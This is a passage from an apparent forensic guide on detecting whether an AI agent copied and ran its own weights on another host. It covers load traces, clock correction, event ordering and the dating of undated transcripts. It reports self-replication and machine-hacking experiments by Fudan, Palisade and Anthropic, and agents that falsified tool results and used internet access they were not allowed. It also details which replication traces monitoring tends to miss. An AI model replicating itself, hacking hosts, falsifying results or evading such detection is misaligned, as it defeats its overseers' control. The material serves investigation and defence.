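Hash checks, backups, scanners and format conversions also read the model's files, but their other traces differ from those of a load. A hash check keeps a processor core busy and uses no GPU memory. A backup sends or writes the data somewhere else, and a scanner usually opens thousands of unrelated files in the same session. A program that converts the weights to four bits per parameter reads 54 GB and writes about 13.5 GB, which may well be preparation for a load. If the only evidence is that something read the files,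 a load is one possible explanation, and on a server with nightly backups it may not be the most likely.

Every file also has an access time, meant to record when a program last read it, but Linux doesn't always update it. Under the usual default setting, Linux updates the access time only if the existing one is no later than the file's last change or is at least a day old. It therefore records the first read after a copy but not further reads in the next 24 hours. If somebody hashes the files on host B at 14:20 and a server loads them at 15:00, the access time stays at 14:20, and an investigator who looked only at that time would miss the load.

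Some administrators turn off access-time recording to reduce disk writes, and some backup programs use a Linux option to read files without updating their access times. Investigators can also destroy this evidence when they compute the hashes, because reading a file can update its access time. They should record the access times first, or work on a read-only image of the disk.

### Loads that look too small or use no GPU

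llama.cpp can run the invented model on an ordinary processor if host B has enough memory, and then GPU telemetry shows nothing. Since llama.cpp maps the files, many monitoring tools count the 54 GB as cached files and not as memory that a program is using. The clearest remaining trace is processor activity. To produce one token, a model of the ordinary kind, which uses all its parameters every time, has to read all its weights from memory. At 50 GB/s, typical of a desktop computer, this takes 1.1 seconds per token. An answer of 300 tokens would keep the processor busy for more than five minutes, which even coarse monitoring is likely to record.

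A quantised copy stores each parameter with fewer bits, so it loads faster and takes up less space on disk and in GPU memory. At four bits per parameter, the invented model takes 4.5 seconds to read instead of 18 and fits on a GPU with 16 GB if its conversations are short. The quantised files have different hashes from the originals on host A. vLLM can also quantise a model while loading it, in which case the disk total is 54 GB but the weights occupy perhaps half of that in GPU memory. If host B has two GPUs, the server may split the weights between them, so an investigator has to add up the memory used on both.

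If the agent copied only its harness, host B loads no model, so host B's GPU telemetry would be empty even if the agent was very active there.

### The Fudan experiments

Self-replication experiments can serve as positive controls, cases in which investigators know the event happened and can check which traces it leaves. How useful they are depends on what the experimenters accepted as proof that the copy ran.

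In the 2024 study at Fudan University, Pan and colleagues told agents to replicate themselves on the same device. The agent with Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and the one with Llama 3.1 70B in five. The appendix reproduces the log of one successful Qwen trial, including the model server's output during the load. The server loaded the weights from 37 files, taking 13 seconds for the first and about five seconds for each of the others. After roughly two minutes, when the server was on its 22nd file, the agent concluded that the server was starting up successfully and moved on to the next task. The output up to that point was good evidence that a load was in progress, but the server could still have run out of memory before finishing.

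The log can also be used to check the assumed reading speed. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 72.7 billion parameters fills about 145 GB, so the server loaded it at roughly 0.8 GB/s. At that rate, the invented model would take about 70 seconds to load, and at least two readings would fall during the rise if they were taken every 30 seconds.

It is much less clear that the server in this trial loaded a copy. The agent's main copy command returned within about a second, far too quickly for an ordinary copy of 145 GB, and its later commands copied a start-up script, the main program and a folder of source code. The log doesn't show where the server got the weights. It probably read the original files, though this isn't certain because a few file systems can duplicate a file instantly by letting both names share the same data. The trial is therefore a good positive control for loading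 a model, but a poor one for loading a model after copying it. Pan and colleagues also report an earlier test in which an agent with a quantised model replicated itself from one machine to another on a local network and ran there independently.

The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), separated the original from the copy more clearly. It tested 32 systems, ten times each. The agent started in one container and had to create a running copy of itself in another, which it could access after logging in. Both containers were on the same physical server, with seven GPUs for the original and one for the copy. Agents had two hours if their model had more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes otherwise.

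A trial counted as a success if a model server and an agent process were running in the second container and the agent answered a tester's greeting. Of the 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once. The systems using Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of their trials, and the one using Qwen2.5-14B in 30%. An answer is better evidence than a start-up message because it shows that the server and agent worked together. But it doesn't show which weights produced it, since almost any chat model can answer a greeting.

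This experiment also shows that an investigator could miss a copied model by looking for GPU memory use equal to the model's full size. Mistral-Large has 123 billion parameters, which take up 246 GB at two bytes each, but the second container had a single 80 GB GPU. The successful copies must have used fewer bits per parameter or kept part of the model in ordinary memory.

### The Palisade experiments

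Palisade went further by requiring agents to get into the second machine without being given a login. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) counted a run as successful if the replica answered requests, and they recorded the earlier stages separately. Their results show how often runs that obtained the weights failed to produce a working model. The table gives the figures for six models and excludes runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

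| Model in the agent | Runs | Weights obtained | Server launched | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Of the 115 runs that obtained the weights, 93 launched a server and 66 got an answer from the replica. An investigator who inferred a running model from a completed copy would have been wrong in more than 40% of those runs. Qwen3.6-27B is the closest match to the invented model, with the same number of parameters, and in 11 of its 27 runs with a copy the agent never launched a server. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent usually launched one, but 20 of its 26 servers never answered, even though a process-start entry for vLLM would have appeared in all 26 cases. These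 rates depend heavily on the model and the harness, so they don't provide a general probability for real cases.

Palisade's most demanding test was a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It copied its weights and harness to the second machine and started an agent there, which did the same on the third, and so on to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The evidence that the copies on the second and third machines ran is unusually strong, because each made the next copy. The researchers stopped the chain at the fourth, which they describe as fully operational. They ran the test only once, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

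Air and colleagues name large transfers, unusual GPU use, new vLLM processes and network scanning as signs that could reveal a replicating agent. But agents used several transfer tools and set up their servers in different ways, so searching for one particular command would miss many of them. Companies that work with AI also move models and start inference servers every day. In some runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, and GPU use would look the same in both cases.

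The Palisade weights also show why file size is a weak test. The Qwen3.5-122B-A10B weights took up about 119 GB, close to one byte per parameter. An investigator who assumed two bytes per parameter would have expected 244 GB.

The main objection to these tests is that the targets were deliberately weak. O'Reilly, in Futurism, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one planted weakness and none of the defences a real deployment would have, the prompt named the target, and the machines already had suitable GPUs. They expect a real agent's main obstacle would be finding such machines on the internet.

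The objection is a strong reason not to use the success rates to predict replication in the wild. It matters less when the tests are used to study loads, because vLLM reads the weights and fills GPU memory in the same way however the agent got in. But a load would be easier to notice on the test machines than on a busy shared cluster. The test machines were running little else, so a sudden 70 GB increase in GPU memory use would stand out, while on a cluster it might look like any other user's job.

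### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The traces are hardest to find on hardware that nobody monitors, such as the household devices in Zhou and Freeman's report of October 2026. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) gives some of the measurements. Anthropic ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, at around 0.39 tokens per second. In a separate test, a nine-billion-parameter model set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware.

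The first result shows only that the boxes can run a model once somebody has put it there, and the second covers one step of replication, so neither shows a model copying itself and then running. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. The objection to Palisade's weak targets therefore applies here too. Anthropic's forecast that small models could replicate by the end of 2026 assumes that they keep improving at their historical rate.

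An investigator would have trouble finding a copy running across the 15 boxes. The 26-billion-parameter model takes up 52 GB at two bytes per parameter, or about 3.5 GB per box if it is split equally. At four bits per parameter, each box would hold less than 1 GB. No box has all the weights, so a search for a full copy on one device would fail, and NVIDIA's tools wouldn't help on hardware without an NVIDIA GPU. But the boxes have to exchange data for every token, and a 300-token answer takes nearly 13 minutes at 0.39 tokens per second. The steady traffic between the boxes during that time may be the clearest sign that the model is running.

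## How are records from clocks that disagree put on one time scale?

To find out whether a program on host B loaded the copy after it arrived, investigators have to compare times from host A, host B, a router and perhaps a cloud provider. If two of their clocks differ by a minute, the merged records can show an effect before its cause. After the August 2003 power failure in the United States and Canada, investigators had to order thousands of events that had happened within nine seconds. *Improving the measurement of system time on remote hosts*, a thesis from James Madison University, reports that this took several months because the clocks disagreed.

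### Why the times differ

A clock's offset is how far it is from a reference, usually Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Its drift is the rate at which the offset changes. Most computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a cheap quartz crystal, which vibrates slightly too fast or too slowly depending on its shape and temperature. According to the thesis, such a clock can gain or lose up to several seconds a day. Engineers measure drift in parts per million, and one part per million is 0.086 seconds a day. "Clock skew" can mean either offset or drift, depending on the author.

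Many computers run a time service, a program that regularly compares the computer's clock with a server's, usually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The service corrects small errors by making the clock run slightly faster or slower for a while. It usually corrects large ones by setting the clock to the right time at once, which is called a step. Administrators can also step a clock by hand.

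Time zones cause some of the largest errors. The traditional Linux log format gives neither a time zone nor an offset from UTC, according to SANS, a security training organisation, so an entry marked 01:59:50 doesn't show the time in UTC. Where clocks go back in autumn, the same local time can occur twice in one night. The thesis recounts a British case in which police seized the computer of a man they suspected of sending images of child abuse. The defence's expert found about 750 records of internet use that seemed to date from the six hours after the seizure, and the defence accused the police of planting evidence. But the computer was set to Pacific time, and the expert had not set his software to allow for the eight-hour difference. The defence withdrew the accusation, and the man pleaded guilty.

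Two smaller errors arise when a program writes its log. A log that keeps only whole seconds normally drops the fraction, so an entry marked 14:00:05 may describe an event just before 14:00:06. A busy program may also read the clock a second or two after the event, which makes the timestamp too late.

### Correcting for steady drift

To measure host B's offset, an investigator can use a machine with the correct time to send host B a request at time t1. Host B replies with its own time, t0, and the reply arrives at t2. If both trips took equally long, host B read its clock halfway between t1 and t2. Becker, Rabenseifner and Wolf (2008), in *Implications of non-constant clock drifts for the timestamps of concurrent events*, write the amount to add to host B's time as:

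o = t1 + (t2 − t1)/2 − t0

Suppose the request leaves at 12:00:00.000 and the reply arrives at 12:00:00.040, carrying host B's time of 12:00:42.020. Then o is −42, so host B's clock is 42 seconds fast. If the two trips took different times, this estimate is off by at most half the round trip, here 0.02 seconds. Investigators can lower that limit by repeating the exchange and using the quickest one.

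In the invented case, suppose a monitoring program found host B 42 seconds fast at noon UTC on Monday, and investigators found it 50 seconds fast at noon on Wednesday. The clock gained 8 seconds in 48 hours, or 172,800 seconds, which is a drift of about 46 parts per million. If it drifted steadily, the number of seconds by which it was fast, h hours after the first measurement, was:

42 + (50 − 42) × h/48

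For an event 12 hours in, this gives 44 seconds. If host B's log records the agent's login at 00:00:52 on Tuesday, the login happened at about 00:00:08.

With only Wednesday's measurement, the investigators would have subtracted 50 seconds and put the login six seconds too early. Dreier, Vanini and colleagues note in *Beyond timestamps* (2024) that investigators usually measure the offset once, when they acquire the evidence, and apply it to the entire timeline, although the clock may have been wrong by a different amount earlier.

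Some evidence suggests that steady drift is a reasonable starting assumption. In *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006) compared how computer clocks behave with what investigators tend to assume about them. According to the thesis, they sampled the clocks of a small business network for a month, using a firewall that ran NTP as the reference. The central Windows server, which had no reliable time source, drifted roughly linearly from about 8 to about 10 seconds off, a rate of less than one part per million. The workstations took their time from this server, so most drifted with it.

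Two machines' clocks can therefore agree closely and both be wrong. If both machines use the same bad time server, an investigator can merge their logs with each other but not with a cloud provider's audit trail. Schatz and colleagues also found several anomalies and concluded that it is very hard to make authoritative statements about clocks on such a network.

### How a step breaks the correction

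Host B's clock may have drifted steadily, or it may have run at the correct rate except when somebody moved it forward by 8 seconds on Monday evening. The two measurements would be the same in both cases, but in the second, the correct adjustment for the midnight login would be 50 seconds, not 44.

Two steps can cause a larger error. Suppose the time service set the clock right on Monday evening, and a restart on Wednesday morning made it 50 seconds fast because the machine's battery-powered hardware clock was wrong. The login at 00:00:52 would then need no correction, and the formula would move it 44 seconds away from its true time. A backward step also makes the clock show some times twice, so after a step back of 42 seconds, each time within a 42-second stretch could refer to either of two moments.

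Gradual corrections cause a milder version of the problem. Becker and colleagues studied computing clusters, whose users need to know the exact order of messages between machines. They found that clock drift stayed nearly constant for a while at a time, then changed abruptly, presumably because of NTP. Even with more stable hardware clocks, a linear correction over an hour left errors of tens of microseconds. A message between machines on one of the clusters took only about four microseconds, so some messages seemed to arrive before they were sent.

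A slow correction of a large clock error matters for a copy that takes minutes, though microseconds don't. When the standard NTP program corrects a clock gradually instead of in one step, it changes the clock by at most 0.5 milliseconds per second. At that rate, removing a 42-second error takes more than 23 hours, and during that time the offset changes about ten times as fast as in the invented case.

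### Finding the offset afterwards

Investigators rarely have a measurement from before the incident, so they have to find the offset in records that already exist.

Time-service logs are the best place to start. On Linux, the common time service chrony logs any correction larger than one second by default. On Windows, the time service's event 261 records the time before and after a correction. *Was the clock correct?* (Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one in which the clock went from 11:29:03.926 to 15:22:59.610, so it had been almost 3 hours and 54 minutes slow. Event 4616 also covers manual changes.

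The system journal on most current Linux machines provides a further check because it saves both the clock time and the time since the machine started with each entry. A step changes only the clock time. If the difference between the two times grows by 8 seconds from one entry to the next, the clock jumped forward by 8 seconds between those entries.

Messages that both machines recorded can show how far apart their clocks were. Suppose host A logs the start of the copy command at 00:00:07.0 and host B logs the resulting login at 00:00:52. Host B's log drops fractions of a second, so its clock showed less than 00:00:53.0 at the login. Since the login came after the command, host B's clock was less than 46 seconds ahead of host A's.

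A message in the other direction gives the opposite limit. Suppose the agent used rsync, host B's audit log shows the last weight file getting its final name at 00:08:34.0, and host A records the end of the copy command at 00:07:50.5. The command ended after the renaming, so host B was at least 43.5 seconds ahead. The investigator now knows the difference to within 2.5 seconds without measuring either clock, but still needs one host's offset from UTC to convert the times to UTC.

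Drift hardly affects this comparison, because at 46 parts per million a clock gains only 0.02 seconds in eight minutes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* similarly estimates the differences between clocks over short periods, for logs from a firewall, web servers and a database.

### Time anchors from outside

A time anchor is an event that investigators can date independently. Vanini and colleagues define it more narrowly as a record that combines the computer's own time with a time from a reliable outside clock. Web traffic contains many of these anchors because a web server normally includes its own time in its reply. Schatz and colleagues matched browser records with another source of timestamps to infer how a computer's clock had behaved.

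Vanini and colleagues tested anchors on pairs of identical Windows virtual machines. In each pair, they set one machine's clock back by several hours, left the other's alone, and carried out the same actions by hand on both machines. On the first pair, they searched Google. Google puts its own time in some web addresses, and the browser's history stores the address together with the computer's time. On the altered machine, the history dated the search to 13:10:52, while the address contained 16:05:55. The difference of 2 hours and 55 minutes matched the change they had made.

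The method can also raise false alarms. Reloading the results on the machine with the correct clock added a visit at 11:36:01 to the history, but the address still contained the time of the original search, 10:44:59. An investigator who treated this as an anchor would conclude that the clock was 51 minutes fast.

Outside clocks can be wrong too. In *A brief study of time*, Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) regularly sampled the clocks of more than 8,000 web servers for over six months. Only about 74% were within ten seconds of UTC, and existing models of clock behavior could not explain some of the others. According to the thesis, they took the servers from a list of top domains, read the times in their web replies, and checked the results by querying the same servers with a second tool, clockdiff. About half responded to clockdiff, and again 74% were within ten seconds. The two tools agreed to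 within ten seconds for 95% of the servers that answered both.

These figures are nearly 20 years old, and most systems now synchronise automatically by default, so the share of accurate servers is probably higher today. In Vanini and colleagues' tests, the heavily used servers all had the right time. Relying on one server is still risky. *Timestamp analysis for quality validation of network forensic data* (2016) proposes comparing the times in replies from several servers, taken from captured network traffic. This should make a single wrong clock easy to spot.

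Even an accurate anchor shows only whether the clock was right at that moment. For their second pair of machines, Vanini and colleagues created a file, which involves no outside clock. On the unaltered machine, the clock was right at the nearest anchors, 96 minutes before the file's creation and 71 minutes after. They still rated this as weak evidence that the clock was right when the file was created, since somebody could have changed the clock and changed it back between the two anchors.

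Vanini and colleagues therefore also looked for anomalies, signs inside the computer that its clock had not advanced normally. On the altered machine, the browser had numbered its visits in order, but visit 118 had an earlier time (13:21:29) than visit 117 (16:55:34). *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions* (Sandvik, 2018) describes a Norwegian court case in which the same kind of evidence showed that a phone's clock had gone back by 24 hours. On the machine with no anomalies, Vanini and colleagues raised their confidence only slightly.

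These experiments covered only Windows machines with clocks that somebody had set back, and the researchers searched by hand for changes they had made themselves. Dreier and colleagues found no general method, in either research or tools, for detecting incorrect clocks. The 2025 survey *SoK Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* argues more broadly that research on reconstructing events has concentrated on narrow tasks and neglected larger problems.

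### Replacing timestamps with intervals

After all these corrections, a timestamp such as 00:00:08 still looks more exact than it is. An event interval avoids this by giving the earliest and latest times at which the event can have happened. To calculate it, an investigator needs the recorded time r, the size q of the log's smallest unit, the lowest and highest plausible offsets, and the longest plausible logging delay d:

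- earliest = r − highest offset − d
- latest = r + q − lowest offset

A positive offset here means the clock is fast. Suppose the investigators trust the 44-second correction to within one second and think host B may record a login up to two seconds late. With r = 00:00:52 and q = 1 second, the earliest possible login time is 52 − 45 − 2 = 5 seconds after midnight, and the latest is 52 + 1 − 43 = 10. The login can therefore only be placed within a five-second interval, although the timestamp has a resolution of one second.

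The uncertainty about the offset matters most when the investigators can't rule out a step. If host B's clock might have been right that night, the lowest plausible offset is zero, and the login could have happened any time from 00:00:05 to 00:00:53. An interval this wide is not very useful, but it is better than a precise time that may be 44 seconds off.

Longer activities need two intervals, one for the start and one for the end. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) uses a definition by Jaquet-Chiffelle and Casey in which an event occupies a closed interval of time instead of a single moment. The copy in the invented example takes nearly eight minutes, so its start and end each have an earliest and a latest time.

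One event certainly came before another if its latest possible time is before the other's earliest possible time. If the intervals overlap, clock times alone may not settle the order. Events that the same clock recorded a short time apart are an exception. Suppose host B logs the login at 00:00:52 and the creation of a file at 00:00:55. Their corrected intervals overlap, but the same offset applies to both, so the login still came first unless the clock stepped in between or host B logged the file's creation more than two seconds late. Investigators should therefore keep the original times and record which clock produced them.

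According to Dreier and colleagues, Hargreaves and Patterson gave every event a minimum and maximum time as early as 2012, but mainstream forensic tools still don't, because such intervals are hard to display and handle.

### Ordering events by cause and effect

Cause and effect can sometimes show the order of events even when clocks can't. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called happened-before, usually written with an arrow. It has three rules:

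- If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If the rules give neither a → b nor b → a, the two events are concurrent. They may have happened hours apart, but the relation doesn't show which came first.

Lamport also described a logical clock, a counter that each process increases with every event and sends with its messages. A process that receives a number higher than its own raises its counter above that number. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause, though a higher number doesn't prove that one event caused another. Most logs in an investigation have no such counters, so investigators must infer the order of events from what the records describe. Dreier and colleagues show that record numbers in a database and line numbers in a log can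 help, because programs usually add entries in order.

In a copy between hosts, the command on host A comes before the login on host B, and the login comes before any file that arrives through it. The size of the files can also set a minimum time for the transfer. A full uncompressed copy at 1 gigabit per second takes at least 432 seconds, whatever the clocks show.

The dependencies between events are not always obvious. Willassen (2008) explains in *Hypothesis-based investigation of digital timestamps* that Gladyshev also accepted an order if it followed the usual course of business or the normal operation of a machine. Willassen considers this open to interpretation and requires that the second event could not have happened without the first. His definition seems safer for AI agents. An agent usually lists a folder before it copies files from it, but it may already have the file names.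 A timeline that assumed the usual order could therefore give the listing the wrong time.

### Narrowing the intervals

Gladyshev and Patel used such dependencies in 2005 in a method they called event time bounding. An event without a timestamp must have happened after everything it depended on and before everything that depended on it. Any known times for those other events limit when it can have happened. The same method can narrow an interval that came from an unreliable clock and help date the actions in a transcript without timestamps.

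Suppose investigators trust host A's clock to within one second. Host A recorded the copy command starting at 00:00:07, so the command actually started between 00:00:06 and 00:00:08. It recorded rsync opening the first weight file at 00:00:08, so that happened between 00:00:07 and 00:00:09. Rsync opens a file for sending only after it has connected to the other machine, so the login on host B must have happened between these two events. This narrows the possible time of the login from 00:00:05–00:00:10 to 00:00:06–00:00:09.

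Investigators can apply the same reasoning to any number of events. If an event depended on another whose earliest possible time is later than its own, they move its earliest time forward to match. If another event depended on it and has an earlier latest possible time, they move its latest time back to match. Narrowing one interval may narrow others, so they repeat the calculation until nothing changes before comparing the intervals for the copy and the load.

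Investigators can also use causal order to test assumptions about a clock. Willassen states a hypothesis about how far off the clock was at each time, corrects all the timestamps accordingly, and looks for an effect that now precedes its cause. In one of his examples, the hypothesis is that the clock was always right. An event is timestamped February 2003, but a second event that depended on it is timestamped December 2002, so the hypothesis is false. A hypothesis is also false if it implies that the clock could never have shown one of the recorded timestamps, for example because the clock jumped forward past that time.

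This test would detect the pair of steps described earlier. If host B's clock was actually right at midnight, the login it recorded at 00:00:52 happened at that time, and host A would have logged the copy command at perhaps 00:00:51. Assuming steady drift and subtracting 44 seconds puts the login at 00:00:08, which is 43 seconds before the command that caused it, so the assumption is wrong.

Willassen stresses that the test can't prove a clock right. If the investigators had made the opposite mistake and put the login 44 seconds too late, it would still follow the command, and the test would miss the error. To catch this error, they would need an event on host B that must come before one on host A, such as the last file being completed on B before the copy command ends on A.

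Becker and colleagues describe a method that automatically repairs such contradictions by moving the receipt of a message, along with nearby events on the same machine, to a later time. This helps in studying how fast a program runs, but in an investigation it could hide a forged timestamp or a wrong match between two records. If an event's earliest possible time is later than its latest, investigators should instead find out whether the error lies in a clock correction, the matching of records or the assumed order of cause and effect.

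## How can actions in an undated transcript be given times?

An investigator can date some actions in host A's undated transcript from entries in the hosts' logs, but many actions leave no entry.

Wijk and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale when they investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the actions in it had no times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them, mostly from the transcripts themselves. They drafted their method during a two-day visit to OpenAI in early August and substantially revised it during another visit ten days later.

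### Finding the real time in a transcript

They first looked for tool results that contained the current time, such as the output of the command "date", which can serve as a time anchor for that point in the transcript. They also used the server times in web replies, but only if a reply was clearly fresh, because a cache may return a stored reply with its original date, hours or days old. Agents in this incident often went through Artifactory, which keeps such a cache, so it would have been easy to mistake an old date for the current time.

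A transcript contains many dates other than the current time, such as when files in a listing last changed or a deadline the agent wrote down. A program that collected everything that looked like a date would wrongly use these to time actions. Wijk and colleagues' script accepted a time only if it came from the right kind of tool call and its result. It then discarded times that didn't fit the transcript's start and end times or the order of its messages. If four successive results give 10:00, 10:40, 10:05 and 10:08, the 10:40 is probably wrong, because the other three are in order.

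Checking the source of a time catches errors that the other checks miss. If an agent reads a file last changed in 2024, that date is obviously outside the run. But if it reads a log entry from five minutes earlier in the same run, the entry's time may fit both the run and the order of the messages, and only its source shows that it isn't the current time.

Wijk and colleagues sometimes used the creation time of an agent's first post on the message board as an additional anchor near the beginning of a transcript. They did this only when they could match the post to the command that created it and the time agreed with nearby anchors.

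The agents' messages might also help, since many contain a four-digit number that looks like a time of day. One message announcing a new mailbox on the board contains "OS2113", and Wijk and colleagues date that mailbox to 21:13 UTC on 9 July. But an agent may repeat a time it saw several minutes earlier, so such a number is weaker evidence than a tool result.

Some transcripts will have far fewer anchors than these. Wijk and colleagues note that agents often learned the time through internet access they were not supposed to have. An agent in a sandbox that works as intended can still run "date" but gets no replies from outside web servers, so its actions may be harder to date.

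### Estimating the times in between

For a message between two anchors, Wijk and colleagues used linear interpolation, which assumes that the agent worked at a constant pace from one anchor to the next. If messages m1 and m2 have the known times t1 and t2, the estimated time of a message m between them is:

t = t1 + (t2 − t1) × (m − m1)/(m2 − m1)

Suppose message 40 occurred at 14:00 and message 50 at 14:05. The agent then averaged half a minute per message, so the estimate for message 44 is 14:02. The estimate counts each action or turn of reasoning as one message, however long it took.

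Messages before the first anchor or after the last have a known time on only one side. Wijk and colleagues extrapolated these times by continuing the pace of the nearby anchors, but only if at least four of those anchors fitted a straight line well. Suppose messages 200, 210, 220 and 230 have the times 09:00, 09:05, 09:10 and 09:15. The pace is steady, so message 240 gets 09:20. Two anchors would not be enough, because a straight line always fits two points perfectly, even if the agent's pace varied a lot. Where they lacked four suitable anchors, they interpolated between the outermost anchor and the transcript's approximate start or end time.

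### How accurate were the estimates?

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid one anchor at a time, estimated its time from the anchors around it, and compared the estimate with the known time. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, the 90th percentile was about one minute, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, but the fifth largest was only about 20 minutes.

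These results probably make the method look better than it is, because anchors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes downloading files and gets 30 timestamped web replies, then works for three hours without learning the time again. If the investigators hide each anchor that has another on both sides, they get 28 tests, all from those ten minutes, when the neighbouring anchors are only seconds away. They get no tests from the three hours, which make up about 95% of the agent's running time and where the estimates are likely to be worst.

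Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They included a test only if the hidden anchor had another anchor on each side and also met a condition on proximity. They write that hiding every anchor in turn would have been better.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions for Wijk and colleagues. Ten of these were anchors, and their times in the transcripts were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between anchors, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes. This second group is a better test of interpolation because the transcript didn't have to contain a time for the action. But ten is a small sample. If one in five such actions were off by an hour, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 11% of the time. Neither test covers actions before the first anchor or after the last, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some estimates near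 the ends of transcripts may be off by hours.

An error of a few minutes hardly matters for a chart of activity per hour, which is one of the main things Wijk and colleagues used the times for. It matters much more when deciding which of two events came first. For example, at least three agents seemed to have falsified a tool result somewhat before the agent whose technique later spread. They weren't sure why other agents had not widely adopted the earlier techniques. One possibility they raise is that the timestamps were inaccurate, in which case the agents that seemed to come first may not have.

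### Why copying weights is a hard case

Wijk and colleagues also point out that their method can be inaccurate when a few tool calls take unusually long. Copying a large model is likely to be one of the longest tool calls in a transcript.

In a variant of the invented case, the connection between the hosts is busy, so copying the 54 GB takes 45 minutes, at an average of 160 megabits per second. The transcript has anchors at message 100 (10:00) and message 160 (11:00). The agent starts the copy in message 110 and waits for it to finish. Message 111 contains the result, and in message 115 the agent starts an inference server on host B.

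Interpolation divides the hour evenly among the 60 steps, giving each one minute. But the copy actually took 45 minutes, which left 15 minutes for the other 59 steps, or about 15 seconds each if they took equal time.

| Message | Event | Interpolated time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Copy starts | 10:10:00 | 10:02:33 |
| 111 | Copy has finished | 10:11:00 | 10:47:33 |
| 115 | Agent starts the server | 10:15:00 | 10:48:34 |

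The interpolated times keep the transcript's actions in the correct order, but they can put those actions in the wrong order relative to events with accurate times from a host's log. In this case, the agent started the server a minute after the copy finished. Host B's audit log shows the last weight file getting its final name at 10:47, but the interpolated transcript puts the server's start at 10:15. The load therefore seems to have happened half an hour before the copy ended, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the server must have loaded some other model.

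The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose somebody else started an inference server on host B at 10:30, when only about 33 of the 54 GB had arrived. The server can't have loaded a complete copy then. But if the investigator uses the transcript's time for the end of the copy, 10:11, the server seems to have started after the copy was complete.

The median error of 12 seconds is weak evidence that a long copy has been timed accurately, because a large error on one 45-minute copy among thousands of short steps would barely change the median. An agent that waits for the copy to finish also runs no other commands, so it can't produce new anchors during those 45 minutes.

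The two anchors show only that message 111 came between 10:00 and 11:00, so its event interval is the whole hour. The interpolated time is a guess within that interval and should not go into the timeline as if it were a log entry with a small error.

The size of the model narrows the interval somewhat. Since a full copy needs at least 7.2 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, message 111 can't have come before about 10:07. The interpolation is therefore wrong, because it leaves one minute for the copy, which would have required 7.2 gigabits per second.

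### Correcting the estimate with other records

The transcript may include how long the command took, as OpenClaw's transcripts sometimes do. Investigators may also be able to calculate the duration from the copying tool's output. In verbose mode, rsync ends with a summary that includes the average speed, and copying 54 GB at 20 MB per second takes 45 minutes.

If the transcript has neither, host A's audit log can show when the copying program started, and host B's can show when the last weight file got its final name. Flow records give the times of the connection's first and last packets, which should be close to these two times. With message 110 at 10:02:33 and message 111 at 10:47:33 as new anchors, interpolation works well again, because the steps before and after the copy each take about the same time.

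The harness sends the model a request for each new turn, so if the inference server on host A logged request times, the copy would appear as a 45-minute gap between two requests. GPU telemetry from host A should show the same gap, as long as nobody else was using the card, because the model generates no text while the agent waits for a tool. Readings every 30 seconds would date both ends of the wait to within about half a minute.

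All these times need the usual clock corrections before they can serve as anchors. This is easy to overlook for times inside the transcript. If the agent ran "date" on host B over SSH, the result has host B's clock error, even though the transcript is from host A.

If the agent started the copy in the background, message 111 doesn't show when the copy finished. Only a later check by the agent or a record from outside the transcript can show that.

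In the Hugging Face case, an investigator could match commands in a transcript to the dated actions that the company recovered, which Schneier describes. A match would give the command a time that doesn't depend on interpolation. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from Hugging Face's timeline, but they don't describe using it to date the transcripts.

The simplest method may be to ask the operator for the exact times of a few actions. OpenAI considered it infeasible to date every action in 1,300 transcripts but retrieved the times of 20. An investigation of alleged self-copying might need only four or five, such as the copy command, its result, the start of the server and the first request to it.

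### When a container resets

Interpolation by message count also assumes that the transcript contains all the messages in their original order. A container reset can break this assumption. According to OpenAI, each run in its evaluations had its own isolated container. Wijk and colleagues report that a reset erased the recent part of the agent's transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but left its posts on the message board. One agent later reasoned about messages it had written but did not remember sending.

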